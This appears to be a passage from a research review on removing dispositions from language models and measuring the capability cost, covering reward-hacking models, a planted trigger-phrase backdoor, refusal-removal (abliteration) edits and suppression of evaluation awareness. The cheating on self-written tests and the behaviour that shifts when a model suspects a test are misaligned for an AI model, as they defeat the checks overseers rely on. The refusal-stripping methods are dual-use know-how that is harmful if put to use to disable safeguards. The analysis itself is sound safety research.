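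A smaller concern is that the models weren't equally capable at the start. Shilov and colleagues found that masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model against its own starting point, but a model that starts with slightly less knowledge may also lose slightly less.

The choice of method affected capability loss far more than the choice of model. Representation misdirection caused about a hundredth of the loss that weight divergence regularization did, so even the most entangled model lost much less under misdirection than the most separated model lost under regularization. But misdirection may also remove less. In a similar experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model treated with misdirection relearned biology from 13 million tokens of biology text, while a model without its biology subnetwork needed 92 million.

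These tests all concern knowledge in very small models, and they measure lost capability as a rise in prediction error on encyclopedia articles. Biology, unlike a habit of cheating, also has its own vocabulary and articles, which a classifier can label.

### Keeping cheating separate during training

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the closest counterpart for a disposition in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They added two sets of neurons to a model before reinforcement learning, one to keep and one to delete afterwards. Attempts that a monitor flagged as reward hacking updated only the deletable neurons, while all other attempts updated both sets.

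In one test, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by writing both a solution and the test that checked it, which made cheating easy. The monitor could detect only one of three ways to cheat. Before the deletion, the model used that cheat in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero. On a version where cheating was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. A control model, in which both sets of neurons learned from every attempt, solved puzzles equally well after the deletion but still cheated about 22% of the time.

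The two models thus had about the same ability but very different amounts of remaining cheating. Ward and colleagues did not measure how much ability the control would lose if its cheating were brought down to zero, so the result is evidence about how completely separation allows a habit to be removed, not about how much ability is lost in removing it.

They also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate records of other models doing coding tasks with tools. Half of the records included cheating. They tested it on 99 tasks of up to 64 turns. When the prompt urged the model to cheat, it never did, while the control cheated on about 80% of tasks. Without that prompt, both cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the control solved more of them. This difference in solved tasks may be chance, since there was only one training run per method and the error bars are wide. But a real loss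 is plausible, because unflagged attempts train both sets of neurons, so some of the useful skill may end up in the set that is deleted.

### Finding components and closing them

Ward and colleagues prepared for the removal before the model had learned to cheat. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Latents to Wires*, started with finished models and looked for the parts that produced a behaviour. Their method, L2W, closes components by setting their output to zero. A component can be an attention head, a hidden unit (which they call a channel) or an expert (a larger block that some models activate only for certain tokens).

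One example is L2W's removal of a model's claims about its own identity. Qwen3.5-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, identifies itself as Qwen. L2W asks it ten questions, and a separate language model judges which answers still contain the claim and marks the words that reveal it. A tool called the Jacobian lens estimates how strongly each component pushed the model towards those words, compared with answers that lack the claim. L2W then tries closing the highest-ranked components one at a time, repeating the questions each time. It generally keeps a component closed if this removes the claim from at least one answer without increasing the total number of answers that contain it.

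The first closures are rarely enough. After L2W closed one group of components, the model stopped calling itself Qwen but named Alibaba instead, so L2W found and closed the components behind that answer too. The search continues until none of the ten answers contains the claim.

Since this search only closes components, it can easily close too many. A restoration pass therefore reopens components, starting with those that contributed least to the behaviour. A component stays open if the behaviour doesn't return and the model passes at least as many as before of ten general questions on language, reasoning, writing, coding and knowledge.

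### The same watermark on one route and on three

Jin and colleagues first tested L2W on a watermark they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B. When a prompt contained the phrase "harbor copper violin", the model would say that two visibly different strings were equal. In one version, they trained only eight channels in layer 30. In the other, they trained three groups of eight channels, one each in layers 10, 20 and 30, in every combination so that each group could produce the watermark alone.

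L2W removed both watermarks from every test question, but the capability loss differed greatly between the two. Cells with three scores show the watermarked model, the model after removal and the model after restoration, in that order.

| | One route | Three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Channels the implant changed | 8 | 24 |
| Components closed by the search | 9 | 315 |
| Components still closed after restoration | 1 | 148 |
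| IFEval | 81.33 → 80.41 → 81.70 | 79.48 → 54.34 → 64.51 |
| ARC-Challenge | 64.76 → 64.68 → 64.85 | 65.70 → 60.58 → 62.80 |
| MMLU | 74.30 → 74.26 → 74.23 | 74.46 → 72.25 → 74.27 |

With one route, closing a single channel was enough, and every score stayed within about a point. With three routes, IFEval fell by 25 points, and restoration recovered only 10 of them. MMLU again barely reflected the damage, ending 0.2 points below its starting value. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites similar evidence from unlearning that fixed benchmarks such as MMLU can miss damage to other knowledge.

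Jin and colleagues gave their watermark three routes, which made it redundant. Their description of it as entangled with general capability by construction seems too strong, because a behaviour can have several independent routes without sharing any of them with a useful skill.

Their audit found no change outside the 24 channels. Restoring the original weights in those channels would therefore remove the watermark without losing any capability, since it would recover the original Qwen, which scores 82.07 on IFEval. L2W didn't find this solution. It closed only 7 of the 24 channels, along with 308 components that the implant had not changed.

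Some of those 308 may have done necessary work for the watermark, such as recognising the trigger phrase. If so, the watermark did share parts with ordinary reading, and closing them would harm both. But the same results could come from a search that closed too much. The two versions also differ in more than the number of routes. The three-route version had a different course of training, and two of its routes are in earlier layers, where a closure can disturb everything that follows. There is also only one model of each version.

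### False and true claims of identity

An identity claim that a model learned in ordinary training is a more realistic target for removal than a planted watermark. Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash usually gives its real name when asked plainly, but certain questions reliably lead it to claim that it is Anthropic's Claude, or Meta's Llama if it reasons before answering. Jin and colleagues removed these false claims, as well as Qwen's true claim about its own identity.

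| Claim | Components closed | Still closed after restoration | IFEval before → after removal → after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM: "Claude" | 23 | 4 | 78.00 → 76.89 → 78.37 |
| GLM with reasoning: "Llama" | 7 | 6 | 86.51 → 86.14 → 86.69 |
| Qwen: "Qwen" or "Alibaba" | 115 | 38 | 82.07 → 74.68 → 79.11 |

Removing the false claims caused no measurable drop on IFEval. With 541 prompts, the standard error of a score near 80% is about 1.7 points, so changes of a point or less are within sampling error. Removing Qwen's true identity lowered the score by 7 points at first and by 3 after restoration. Qwen's developers presumably trained that claim more deliberately, which may have given the model more routes to it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

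The evidence that the false claims were completely removed is weak. The search used three questions for "Claude" and two for "Llama", and the final check used three more for each. A claim of identity is also closer to a memorised fact than to a habit such as cheating, which can take a different form in every task.

### Ten questions against 541

Jin and colleagues also measured the cost of removing a model's refusal to write fictional adult content. They compared L2W with directional ablation, which acts on a single direction in the model's activations. In the table, the residual is the number of refusals on the questions used in the search and on ten held-out questions.

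| Model | State | Residual | General questions passed | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 6/6 and 10/10 | 10/10 | 73.63 | 82.07 |
| Qwen | L2W after restoration | 0/6 and 0/10 | 10/10 | 61.12 | 58.78 |
| Qwen | Directional ablation | 1/6 and 1/10 | 10/10 | 73.19 | 80.96 |
| GLM | Original | 5/5 and 10/10 | 10/10 | 73.37 | 78.00 |
| GLM | L2W after restoration | 0/5 and 0/10 | 10/10 | 63.47 | 60.63 |
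| GLM | Directional ablation | 0/5 and 1/10 | 10/10 | 72.94 | 78.93 |
| GLM with reasoning | Original | 5/5 and 10/10 | 10/10 | 83.26 | 86.51 |
| GLM with reasoning | L2W after restoration | 0/5 and 0/10 | 10/10 | 76.78 | 81.70 |
| GLM with reasoning | Directional ablation | 0/5 and 0/10 | 10/10 | 83.90 | 84.66 |

L2W's restoration pass recovered all of the lost performance on the ten general questions, but the three models were still 23, 17 and 5 points down on IFEval. The small number of questions only partly explains the gap. Qwen kept about 72% of its IFEval score, and if it had a 72% chance of keeping each of ten independent abilities, it would have passed all ten questions only about 4% of the time. The questions were probably also easier than IFEval, which counts a prompt as passed only if the answer satisfies every instruction in it. More importantly, the restoration pass had used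 the same ten questions to decide which components to reopen, so a perfect score on them shows that the pass met its own target.

Directional ablation kept the benchmark scores roughly level but left some refusals in two of the three configurations. Jin and colleagues see a trade-off, in which L2W removes the refusals completely but lowers capability. The evidence for the capability loss is strong, since 23 points on IFEval amount to about 126 prompts. The evidence that L2W removes more refusals is weaker, because the difference is only two refusals in 16 answers for Qwen and one in 15 for GLM. On the held-out questions alone, the two methods differ by one answer per model, which could easily be chance.

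### How much of the cost comes from the method

One way to divide the blame is to ask what the best available method would lose:

unavoidable cost at a given residual = the lowest cost of any method that reaches that residual

Any capability loss beyond the unavoidable part is due to the method's imprecision. Nobody can try every method, but the loss from each one that succeeds is an upper limit on the unavoidable loss. For the three-route watermark, that limit is zero, because restoring the original weights of 24 channels would remove the watermark without reducing capability.

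For refusal, the two methods can be compared at matched residuals only on GLM with reasoning, where both reached zero on every question. L2W lowered scores by 4.8 points on IFEval and 6.5 on MMLU. Directional ablation lowered IFEval by 1.9 points and raised MMLU by 0.6, both within the range of chance. On these benchmarks, most of the capability loss under L2W therefore came from the method itself rather than from removing refusal, although unchanged benchmark scores can hide finer changes.

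In the other two configurations, the residuals don't quite match, so entanglement could in principle account for more of the loss. Jin and colleagues attribute L2W's losses there to entanglement. But directional ablation removed 14 of Qwen's 16 refusals while lowering its IFEval score by about one point. For the attribution to hold, removing the last two would have to lower the score by another 22 points. The last cases of a disposition can be the most damaging to remove, but such a steep rise would need direct evidence. Benchmark scores from an earlier stage of L2W's search, when a few refusals remained, would help settle this.

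Setting a component to zero may itself cause much of the capability loss. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that this deletes the component's information but can also send a false signal to later layers, which may never have received a zero there in training. They compared zero with the least harmful constant on a task where GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to work out which of two people had received an object. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the damage that zero did. That result concerns single components in an old model, and hundreds of closures in a newer one may behave differently. Repeating L2W with better constants would show how much of its capability loss is due to false signals.

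The number of closures doesn't explain the losses by itself. In Qwen, the search closed 115 components to remove the identity claim and 140 to remove refusal, but IFEval fell by 7 points for the identity claim and 27 for refusal. After restoration, the identity edit had 38 closures and a 3-point loss, while the refusal edit had 56 closures and a 23-point loss. Jin and colleagues did not report a random-edit control, and this comparison is only a rough substitute because some components matter much more than others. But it suggests that the components involved in refusal also contribute a lot to general capability.

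That is compatible with the small capability loss from directional ablation. A component can contribute to both refusal and instruction-following even if the two are mostly separate directions in the model's activations. Closing the component then damages both, while acting on one direction damages mainly one of them. Whether a disposition counts as entangled therefore depends partly on whether the method acts on components or directions, and a large capability loss under one method is weak evidence that the disposition and the skill are inseparable.

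## Removing refusals: what finer probes find when benchmarks stay level

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that editing a chat model's internals can suppress its refusals with little loss on benchmarks, as Fafuła (2026) recounts in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*. There are exceptions. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports that one editing tool lowered Yi-1.5-9B's GSM8K score by 18.8 points, to 52%, while another left it at 72%. Jin and colleagues' L2W also lost a lot of capability while removing refusals.

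Level benchmark scores are harder to interpret than falling ones, because the edit may have done no harm or the benchmarks may be too coarse to detect the harm. Researchers have therefore also examined the model's token probabilities, individual answers, judgements and weights. These probes nearly always find a change, but it is much harder to tell whether the change is a loss of capability.

### Comparing next-token probabilities

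Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of next-token probabilities, P, lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

The sum runs over all tokens x. It is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is", and only three tokens are possible:

| Token | Original model (P) | Edited model (Q) | P × ln(P ÷ Q) |
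|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.0851 |

The formula does not depend on which answer is right. Here the right answer became less probable, which looks like a loss. If the original model had given 0.7 to Sydney and 0.2 to Canberra, the same shift would have made the right answer more probable, and the divergence would still be 0.085. If the three tokens were "Yes", "Sure" and "Certainly" at the start of a reply, the shift would hardly matter.

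The size of the divergence also doesn't determine whether the model's answer changes. Canberra is still the most probable token in the table, so a model that always picks the top token gives the same answer. Suppose instead that the two leading tokens had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, and the edit swapped those probabilities. The divergence would be only 0.001, but the answer would change.

Researchers also compute the published figures in different ways. Some measure the original model against the edited one, and others do the reverse, which in the example gives 0.092 instead of 0.085. Some compare only the first token of a reply, which takes less compute, and others average over every token of a full answer.

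### Perplexity on correct solutions

Perplexity does take account of the right answer if the text is a correct solution, such as a worked answer to an arithmetic problem. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ T) × Σ ln p(token t, given all earlier tokens))

A rise in perplexity means that the edited model gives the correct solution less probability. But averaging can hide changes at individual tokens. A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 has a perplexity of 2.3, and so does one that gives them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Perplexity also rises if the edited model shifts probability to a different wording of the same solution. And because the evaluator supplies all the earlier tokens, the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

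Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, used both probes on five small models. The study compares a standard refusal edit with a "cleaned" one, designed to disturb mathematics, coding and style less. These results are for text from Wikipedia, with the standard edit first and the cleaned edit second in each cell:

| Model | Refusals left | Rise in perplexity | First-token KL |
|---|---|---|---|
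| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0%, 0% | 1.568, 0.028 | 0.622, 0.018 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0%, 0% | 0.431, −0.024 | 2.088, 0.044 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42%, 2% | 0.658, 0.004 | 1.337, 0.016 |
| Ministral-3B | 0%, 2% | 0.050, 0.060 | 0.097, 0.018 |
| Ministral-14B | 12%, 0% | 1.000, 0.040 | 0.723, 0.026 |

Cristofano measures the edited model's divergence from the original, so the standard edit's score of 2.088 means that the first tokens the edited model would write were typically about eight times as probable under it as under the original. With the other edit, which scored 0.044, they were less than 5% more probable. Both edits left the 4B model with no refusals, so removal was matched, and the standard edit clearly changed the model far more.

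Cristofano attributes the larger shifts to damage to abilities entangled with refusal. But the two probes give different rankings of how much the standard edit changed each model. The 4B model ranks first of five by first-token divergence but only fourth by perplexity. On Ministral-3B, the standard edit produced five times the divergence of the cleaned edit, though their perplexities were almost the same.

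Perplexity on correct solutions would be more informative than perplexity on Wikipedia, but Cristofano reports it only for the original models and the cleaned edit, so these results don't show whether the edit with a divergence of 2.088 harmed the model's mathematics. After the cleaned edit, perplexity on GSM8K solutions rose by at most 0.04. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, it fell by 2% to 5% in all five models. A small change in style seems a likelier cause than better programming, for example if the models now assigned less probability to chat around the code. Cristofano reasonably argues that accuracy is too blunt to catch early damage, but also accepts that these proxies can't replace tests of what the model does.

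### Whether a shift is a loss of ability

Some of the best evidence comes from compression, which produces many slightly altered copies of the same model. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B. Both produced a divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and changed the top token about equally often, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

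In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 compressed copies of one model and 41 of another on benchmarks that included coding, mathematics and tool calling. Across all the copies, those with a higher KL divergence from the original tended to have lower average scores, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 for the two models. Among the 17 and 16 copies closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. Nikolić and colleagues had set the boundary of this group at a point where the correlation was no longer significant, which is somewhat circular, but the correlations were similar (−0.07 and −0.23) among all the copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score. KL divergence can therefore identify a badly damaged model, but it is little help in ranking nearly intact ones, which careful removal should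 produce.

A very small divergence is more reassuring. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) perturbed six models and found that accuracy held steady while the divergence stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the divergence. A deliberate edit could behave differently because it concentrates its effect on particular behaviour.

Studies of further training disagree about how well divergence predicts lost ability. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a model's divergence from its starting point, measured on the newly learned task, reliably predicts how much it forgets of other tasks. In a small experiment with images of digits and clothing, results from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fell on a single curve of forgetting against divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence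 and forgetting in language models, and models that diverged more did not always forget more.

The largest comparison of refusal edits, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), covers 56 edited models and five benchmarks. First-token divergence had almost no correlation with the change in average capability (−0.03). Young also measured how much less likely each edited model was to produce the original model's complete answers to 350 harmless prompts. This measure had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in average capability, so models that drifted further over a whole answer tended to lose more capability.

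That does not make first-token divergence useless in general, because Young's search had already selected models with a value of at most 0.1, and a correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range. But staying within that limit did not guarantee that a model kept its capabilities, since a model can begin an answer just as before and go wrong later. One edited copy of Gemma-4-31B met the limit and still lost 53 points on HumanEval and 10 on IFEval.

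### The same accuracy with different answers

Two models with the same score may get different questions right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a flip. If an edited model loses L right answers and gains G new ones on a benchmark of N questions, then

change in accuracy = (G − L) ÷ N

flip rate = (G + L) ÷ N

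If a compressed model loses 60 correct answers and gains 60 others on 1,000 questions, its accuracy doesn't change, but its flip rate is 12%. Dutta and colleagues found this pattern across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original while the flip rate reached 13.6%. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning, two of the schemes flipped 12% to 30% of answers.

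Gains keep up with losses even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin in probability between a model's two most likely answers. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's margin averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer with a smaller margin, so compressing the model to 4 bits per weight changed 13.2% of its wrong answers but only 5.0% of its right ones.

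A flip rate therefore partly measures how many close decisions a benchmark contains, and some of those are exact ties. Felicio found that rounding left two tokens tied for first place at a median of 1.2% of steps. At those steps, almost any disturbance can decide which token is chosen. For a refusal edit, the number to report would be its flip rate minus that of a random-edit control.

Flips also help explain why KL divergence predicts scores so poorly in nearly intact models. Among the copies closest to the originals, Nikolić and colleagues found that KL divergence correlated with the total number of flips (0.94 for one model and 0.55 for the other), but more weakly with the share of flips that were gains (−0.14 and −0.41).

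Dutta and colleagues offer some evidence that flips matter to users. They tested the compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 out of 10 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterwards. But some compressed versions of smaller models scored higher than the originals, which they attribute to noise in the judging. They regard flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed.

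### 21,600 stock calls

Fafuła looked for changes in judgement using a simulated investment fund in which language models discuss companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. One model plays the research director, who reads four analysts' briefs and a debate, then predicts whether a share will rise or fall over the coming weeks. Fafuła kept the reading material fixed and changed only the model playing the director.

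The four models were an original and a refusal-edited copy from each of two families, Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model made five calls on each of 60 shares in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 calls. The two originals never refused in making their 10,800 calls, so the edit had no refusals to remove, and any difference it made was a side effect.

The table gives the edited model's result minus the original's, with 95% intervals where they matter most:

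| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that a share would rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Calls with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |
| Length of the required argument against its own call | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of that argument | −0.95 | −2.17 |

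Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals. The market's rise over the period can't explain the gap, because both models in each pair received the same evidence. The gap also persisted in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Qwen's confidence rose and Gemma's fell, but Gemma's change was much smaller, at less than a hundredth of the scale.

All four models returned valid structured data every time, and the edited Qwen matched its original on every other format check. For Gemma, the share of replies that named a concrete price or level at which it would reverse its call fell from 95% to 85% after the edit. Fafuła concludes that poorer instruction-following doesn't explain the shifts, which is convincing for Qwen. The format results are weaker evidence that no skill was lost, because a check that both models pass every time can't detect a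 small decline.

This experiment shows that the edit changed the model's judgement, but it does not show a loss of skill, because the original models had no forecasting ability to lose. Weekly share movements are close to random, and none of the four models did better than holding the shares. The edited Gemma's calls returned an average of 0.57% in rising weeks and lost 0.61% in falling ones, as one would expect from optimistic forecasts. On a task with real answers, the same optimism could lower the score, or raise it if the original model had been too pessimistic.

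Fafuła did not include a random-edit control, so an irrelevant edit of the same size might also have made the models more optimistic. Both families shifted in the same direction, but this is only weak evidence against that possibility, because two random shifts would agree in direction half the time. A single outside editor made both edited copies and has not fully published the procedure, so the copies may also differ from the originals in ways unrelated to refusal.

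Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the main data. One, that edited models would be more optimistic, held. Another was that edited models would less often state a confidence of 0.45 or below, but hardly any calls from any model had confidence that low. After seeing the data, Fafuła tried a threshold of 0.60 and found that Gemma's low-confidence calls rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of the prediction. The third prediction, that edited models would use fewer words of doubt, required a word list fixed in advance, but Fafuła wrote the list only afterwards.

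Some other departures from the plan were less serious. Fafuła had planned to extend the study from 20 large companies to 40 medium-sized ones only if the first results showed an effect, and made that decision partly on data later discarded. The repeated run met the condition more clearly. The analysis also resampled whole weeks, which is more cautious than combining the five calls on each share. Fafuła discloses all of this, but only the rise in optimism counts as a confirmed prediction.

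### When the software differs too

Fafuła's earlier pilot had two software problems that could have been mistaken for effects of the edit. First, it compared an original model with an edited copy that different software had compressed, and the edited copy seemed to express less doubt. With uncompressed models, the edited Gemma instead stated slightly lower confidence than its original. Second, five repeats of the same call disagreed 45% of the time in the pilot, compared with 5% to 9% in the main study.

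The other problem, in the main study, was that the edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that formats a conversation as text for the model. This template wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and turned line breaks into visible symbols, so the two Gemma models received different prompts. Fafuła found this by checking the prompts token by token, discarded the whole run and repeated it with the original model's template.

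Hardware and numerical software can distort the other probes too. Young had to rebuild some of the edited models after selecting them. Rebuilding on a different graphics processor from the one used in the search changed the number of refusals on 100 test prompts by 5 to 9, compared with at most 2 on the original machine. One rebuilt copy of Gemma-4-31B had a first-token divergence of 0.107, above the limit of 0.1 that Young had used to select it. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the KL divergence function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, is least reliable for the models closest to the original and can even return negative values, which are mathematically impossible.

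An easy safeguard is to run the original model through both sets of software before testing any edit. The divergence should be zero, and any that appears is the smallest effect the comparison can detect.

### When weights and answers disagree

One can also look for damage in the weights, as Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) did in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* after removing dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security from models. They removed knowledge rather than a disposition, but the measurement problem is the same.

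For each weight, they calculated how strongly the model's prediction error on a text responds to a small change in that weight, then squared the result and averaged it over many texts. If F is the list of these values for all the weights they examined,

shift = ‖F before − F after‖ ÷ ‖F before‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector. A well-aimed removal should produce a larger shift on the dangerous material than on neighbouring material, such as ordinary biology. By the same logic, accuracy should fall further on dangerous questions than on neighbouring ones. Ataee and Triantafillou computed both gaps for 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The two were essentially uncorrelated, at −0.13, and for four methods they had opposite signs. Those four are in the table, together with representation misdirection, for which the two gaps agreed. Paired cells give the dangerous material first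 and the neighbouring material second.

| Method | Shift in weight sensitivity | Relative drop in accuracy | Perplexity on neighbouring text, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation misdirection | 7.1%, 6.0% | 48%, 28% | 10² |
| Adaptive version of it | 6.4%, 6.6% | 54%, 49% | 10⁵ |
| Negative preference optimization | 6.1%, 12.2% | 29%, 16% | 10³⁰ |
| Simplified version of it | 6.6%, 11.6% | 32%, 23% | 10²⁹ |
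| DPO | 7.6%, 17.8% | 9%, 7% | 10²⁸ |

DPO barely harmed neighbouring knowledge when judged by the model's answers, but when judged by the weights, it disturbed that knowledge more than twice as much as its target. Ataee and Triantafillou leave open which measure is right. The weights may have changed in ways that don't affect behaviour, or the questions may have missed real damage. They also point out that nobody knows where in the weights a piece of knowledge is stored, so the method's locations can't be checked against a known answer. The two measures clearly disagree only for DPO, because for the other three methods the error margins of the two shifts overlap.

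The perplexity figures help somewhat in deciding which is right. A model that guessed evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000. After DPO, perplexity on neighbouring text was many orders of magnitude higher. Such a model could still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test, but it probably could not write an ordinary paragraph about virology. This suggests that the questions missed real damage, although confirming it would require a writing test.

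### What a probe can establish without a task

There is one case in which a probe alone can rule out a serious loss. If two models sample whole answers with probabilities P and Q, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far their success rates can differ on any task marked right or wrong:

difference in success rate ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) ÷ 2)

The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers from the original model. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 percentage points, it must be no more than 0.005 nats. Few useful edits are likely to meet that limit. For an answer of 200 tokens, it allows an average of 0.000025 nats per token, more than a thousand times less than the first-token divergence of 0.044 that Cristofano measured after the cleaned edit of Qwen3-VL-4B.

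Above that level, the inequality allows for a loss but does not show that one occurred. An extreme rise in perplexity on correct solutions is strong evidence of damage, and a moderate divergence over full answers is a good reason to test further. Measuring the capability loss still requires giving both models the task and checking which completes it.

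## Removing evaluation awareness: how small a loss a test can detect

Language models can sometimes detect that a prompt comes from a test rather than a real user, and some write down the suspicion while reasoning. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is a problem for anyone using tests to predict how a model will behave after release. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled responses to harmful requests from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The model refused 35% of the time when it didn't mention a test, and 80% when it wrote that the user was testing its willingness to refuse. Part of this gap may come from the requests, since a blatantly harmful one could prompt both the suspicion and the refusal. Still, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's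 alignment because the model mentioned tests too often.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic, and AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, built a tool that simulates real deployments. Another is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, which *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* does by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. Any such edit has to leave the model's abilities intact, because a model that can no longer carry out a difficult act of sabotage will look safer than the original even if it is just as willing to attempt one.

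### Freezing neurons

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for the neurons (hidden units) behind these remarks. They worked mainly with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The model attempted 176 harmful tasks five times each, and another model marked the sentences in which it suspected a test. For each of QwQ's 1.77 million neurons, they then calculated

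d = (mean activation in marked sentences − mean activation in the rest of the same reasoning) ÷ standard deviation

They ranked the neurons by the absolute value of d and froze the top 1,000 to 30,000 (0.06% to 1.7% of the total). A frozen neuron always outputs its mean from the unmarked text, whatever the input. This is less disruptive than setting it to zero, which Li and Janson showed can send a false signal to later layers. But the model also loses whatever else the neuron contributed. The means come from reasoning about harmful tasks, so they may suit mathematics problems less well.

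With 5,000 frozen neurons, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Feng and colleagues also tried QwQ on EvalAwareBench, with three runs of each of 100 tasks that contained eight hints of a test. The share fell from 18.7% (56 of 300 responses) to 2.7% (8 responses) with 1,000 frozen neurons and to 0.3% (1 response) with 30,000.

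Evaluation awareness can grow during reinforcement learning, which makes it more like a habit of cheating than a planted backdoor is. Feng and colleagues compared three training stages of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model mentioned tests about as often after supervised fine-tuning as after DPO, but much more often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

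### What a random edit rules out

Freezing thousands of neurons might stop a model from mentioning tests just by disturbing it. To check this, Feng and colleagues froze the same number of other neurons in each layer, chosen at random from outside the top 50,000. This random-edit control barely changed how often the models mentioned tests, so the fall depended on which neurons were frozen, not just how many.

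They did not run the control on EvalAwareBench, so they can't rule out general disturbance as the cause of the fall from 56 responses to 8, though the control's results elsewhere make it unlikely. Other studies give mixed evidence on how large an effect an irrelevant edit can have. An Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that random steering vectors had much smaller effects than the intended one. But Zhuang and Aranguri cite a replication on a large open model in which unrelated vectors could match the effects of the dedicated ones.

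The control made the most difference when Feng and colleagues measured unspoken awareness. They found a direction in QwQ's activations that separates test prompts from ordinary ones, then measured how far each edit moved the activations away from the test side before the model wrote anything. Freezing 30,000 targeted neurons moved them by 1.98 units, compared with 1.07 for 30,000 random neurons. More than half of the apparent reduction in awareness could therefore have come from any edit of that size.

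The same comparison helps explain side effects. On questions where QwQ never mentioned a test, with or without the edit, freezing the targeted neurons lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while the random edit lowered them to 54.5%. About 2 of the 10 points therefore came from editing itself, and the other 8 came from these specific neurons, which evidently also contribute to refusal.

The two edits freeze the same number of neurons, spread the same way over layers, but they may not disturb the model equally. Freezing a neuron that hardly ever changes has almost no effect. If the random neurons normally vary less than the targeted ones, the control understates the damage that an equally strong irrelevant edit would do. A stricter control would change the model's activations by the same amount as the targeted edit.

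### Which awareness went away

Zhuang and Aranguri found that Qwen3-32B sometimes wrote that the user was testing what it could do, such as following complicated instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing what it would agree to do. It complied with 57% of harmful requests when it wrote that the test was about capability, but only 25% when it wrote that the test was about safety.

On EvalAwareBench, Feng and colleagues counted only remarks about safety tests, so the fall from 18.7% to 0.3% does not show whether QwQ also stopped suspecting capability tests. On the other benchmarks, they counted any suspicion of a test, but not the suspicion that a scenario was fictional.

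Suppression can also change the mix of remarks a model makes about being tested. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B away from evaluation awareness, the share of these remarks that named neither kind of test rose from 18.5% to 41.9%. They can't tell whether steering changed how the model described the test or removed some kinds of remark more than others. Either way, two edits that each halve the number of remarks could affect behaviour differently.

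A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues found that all six open models they examined internally distinguished test prompts from real conversations to some degree. Yet even the model that showed awareness most often gave some sign of it in only 6.1% of its responses, and the internal signal hardly predicted which ones (correlations were below 0.19). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of awareness across 37 open models and found that only 1 of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant.

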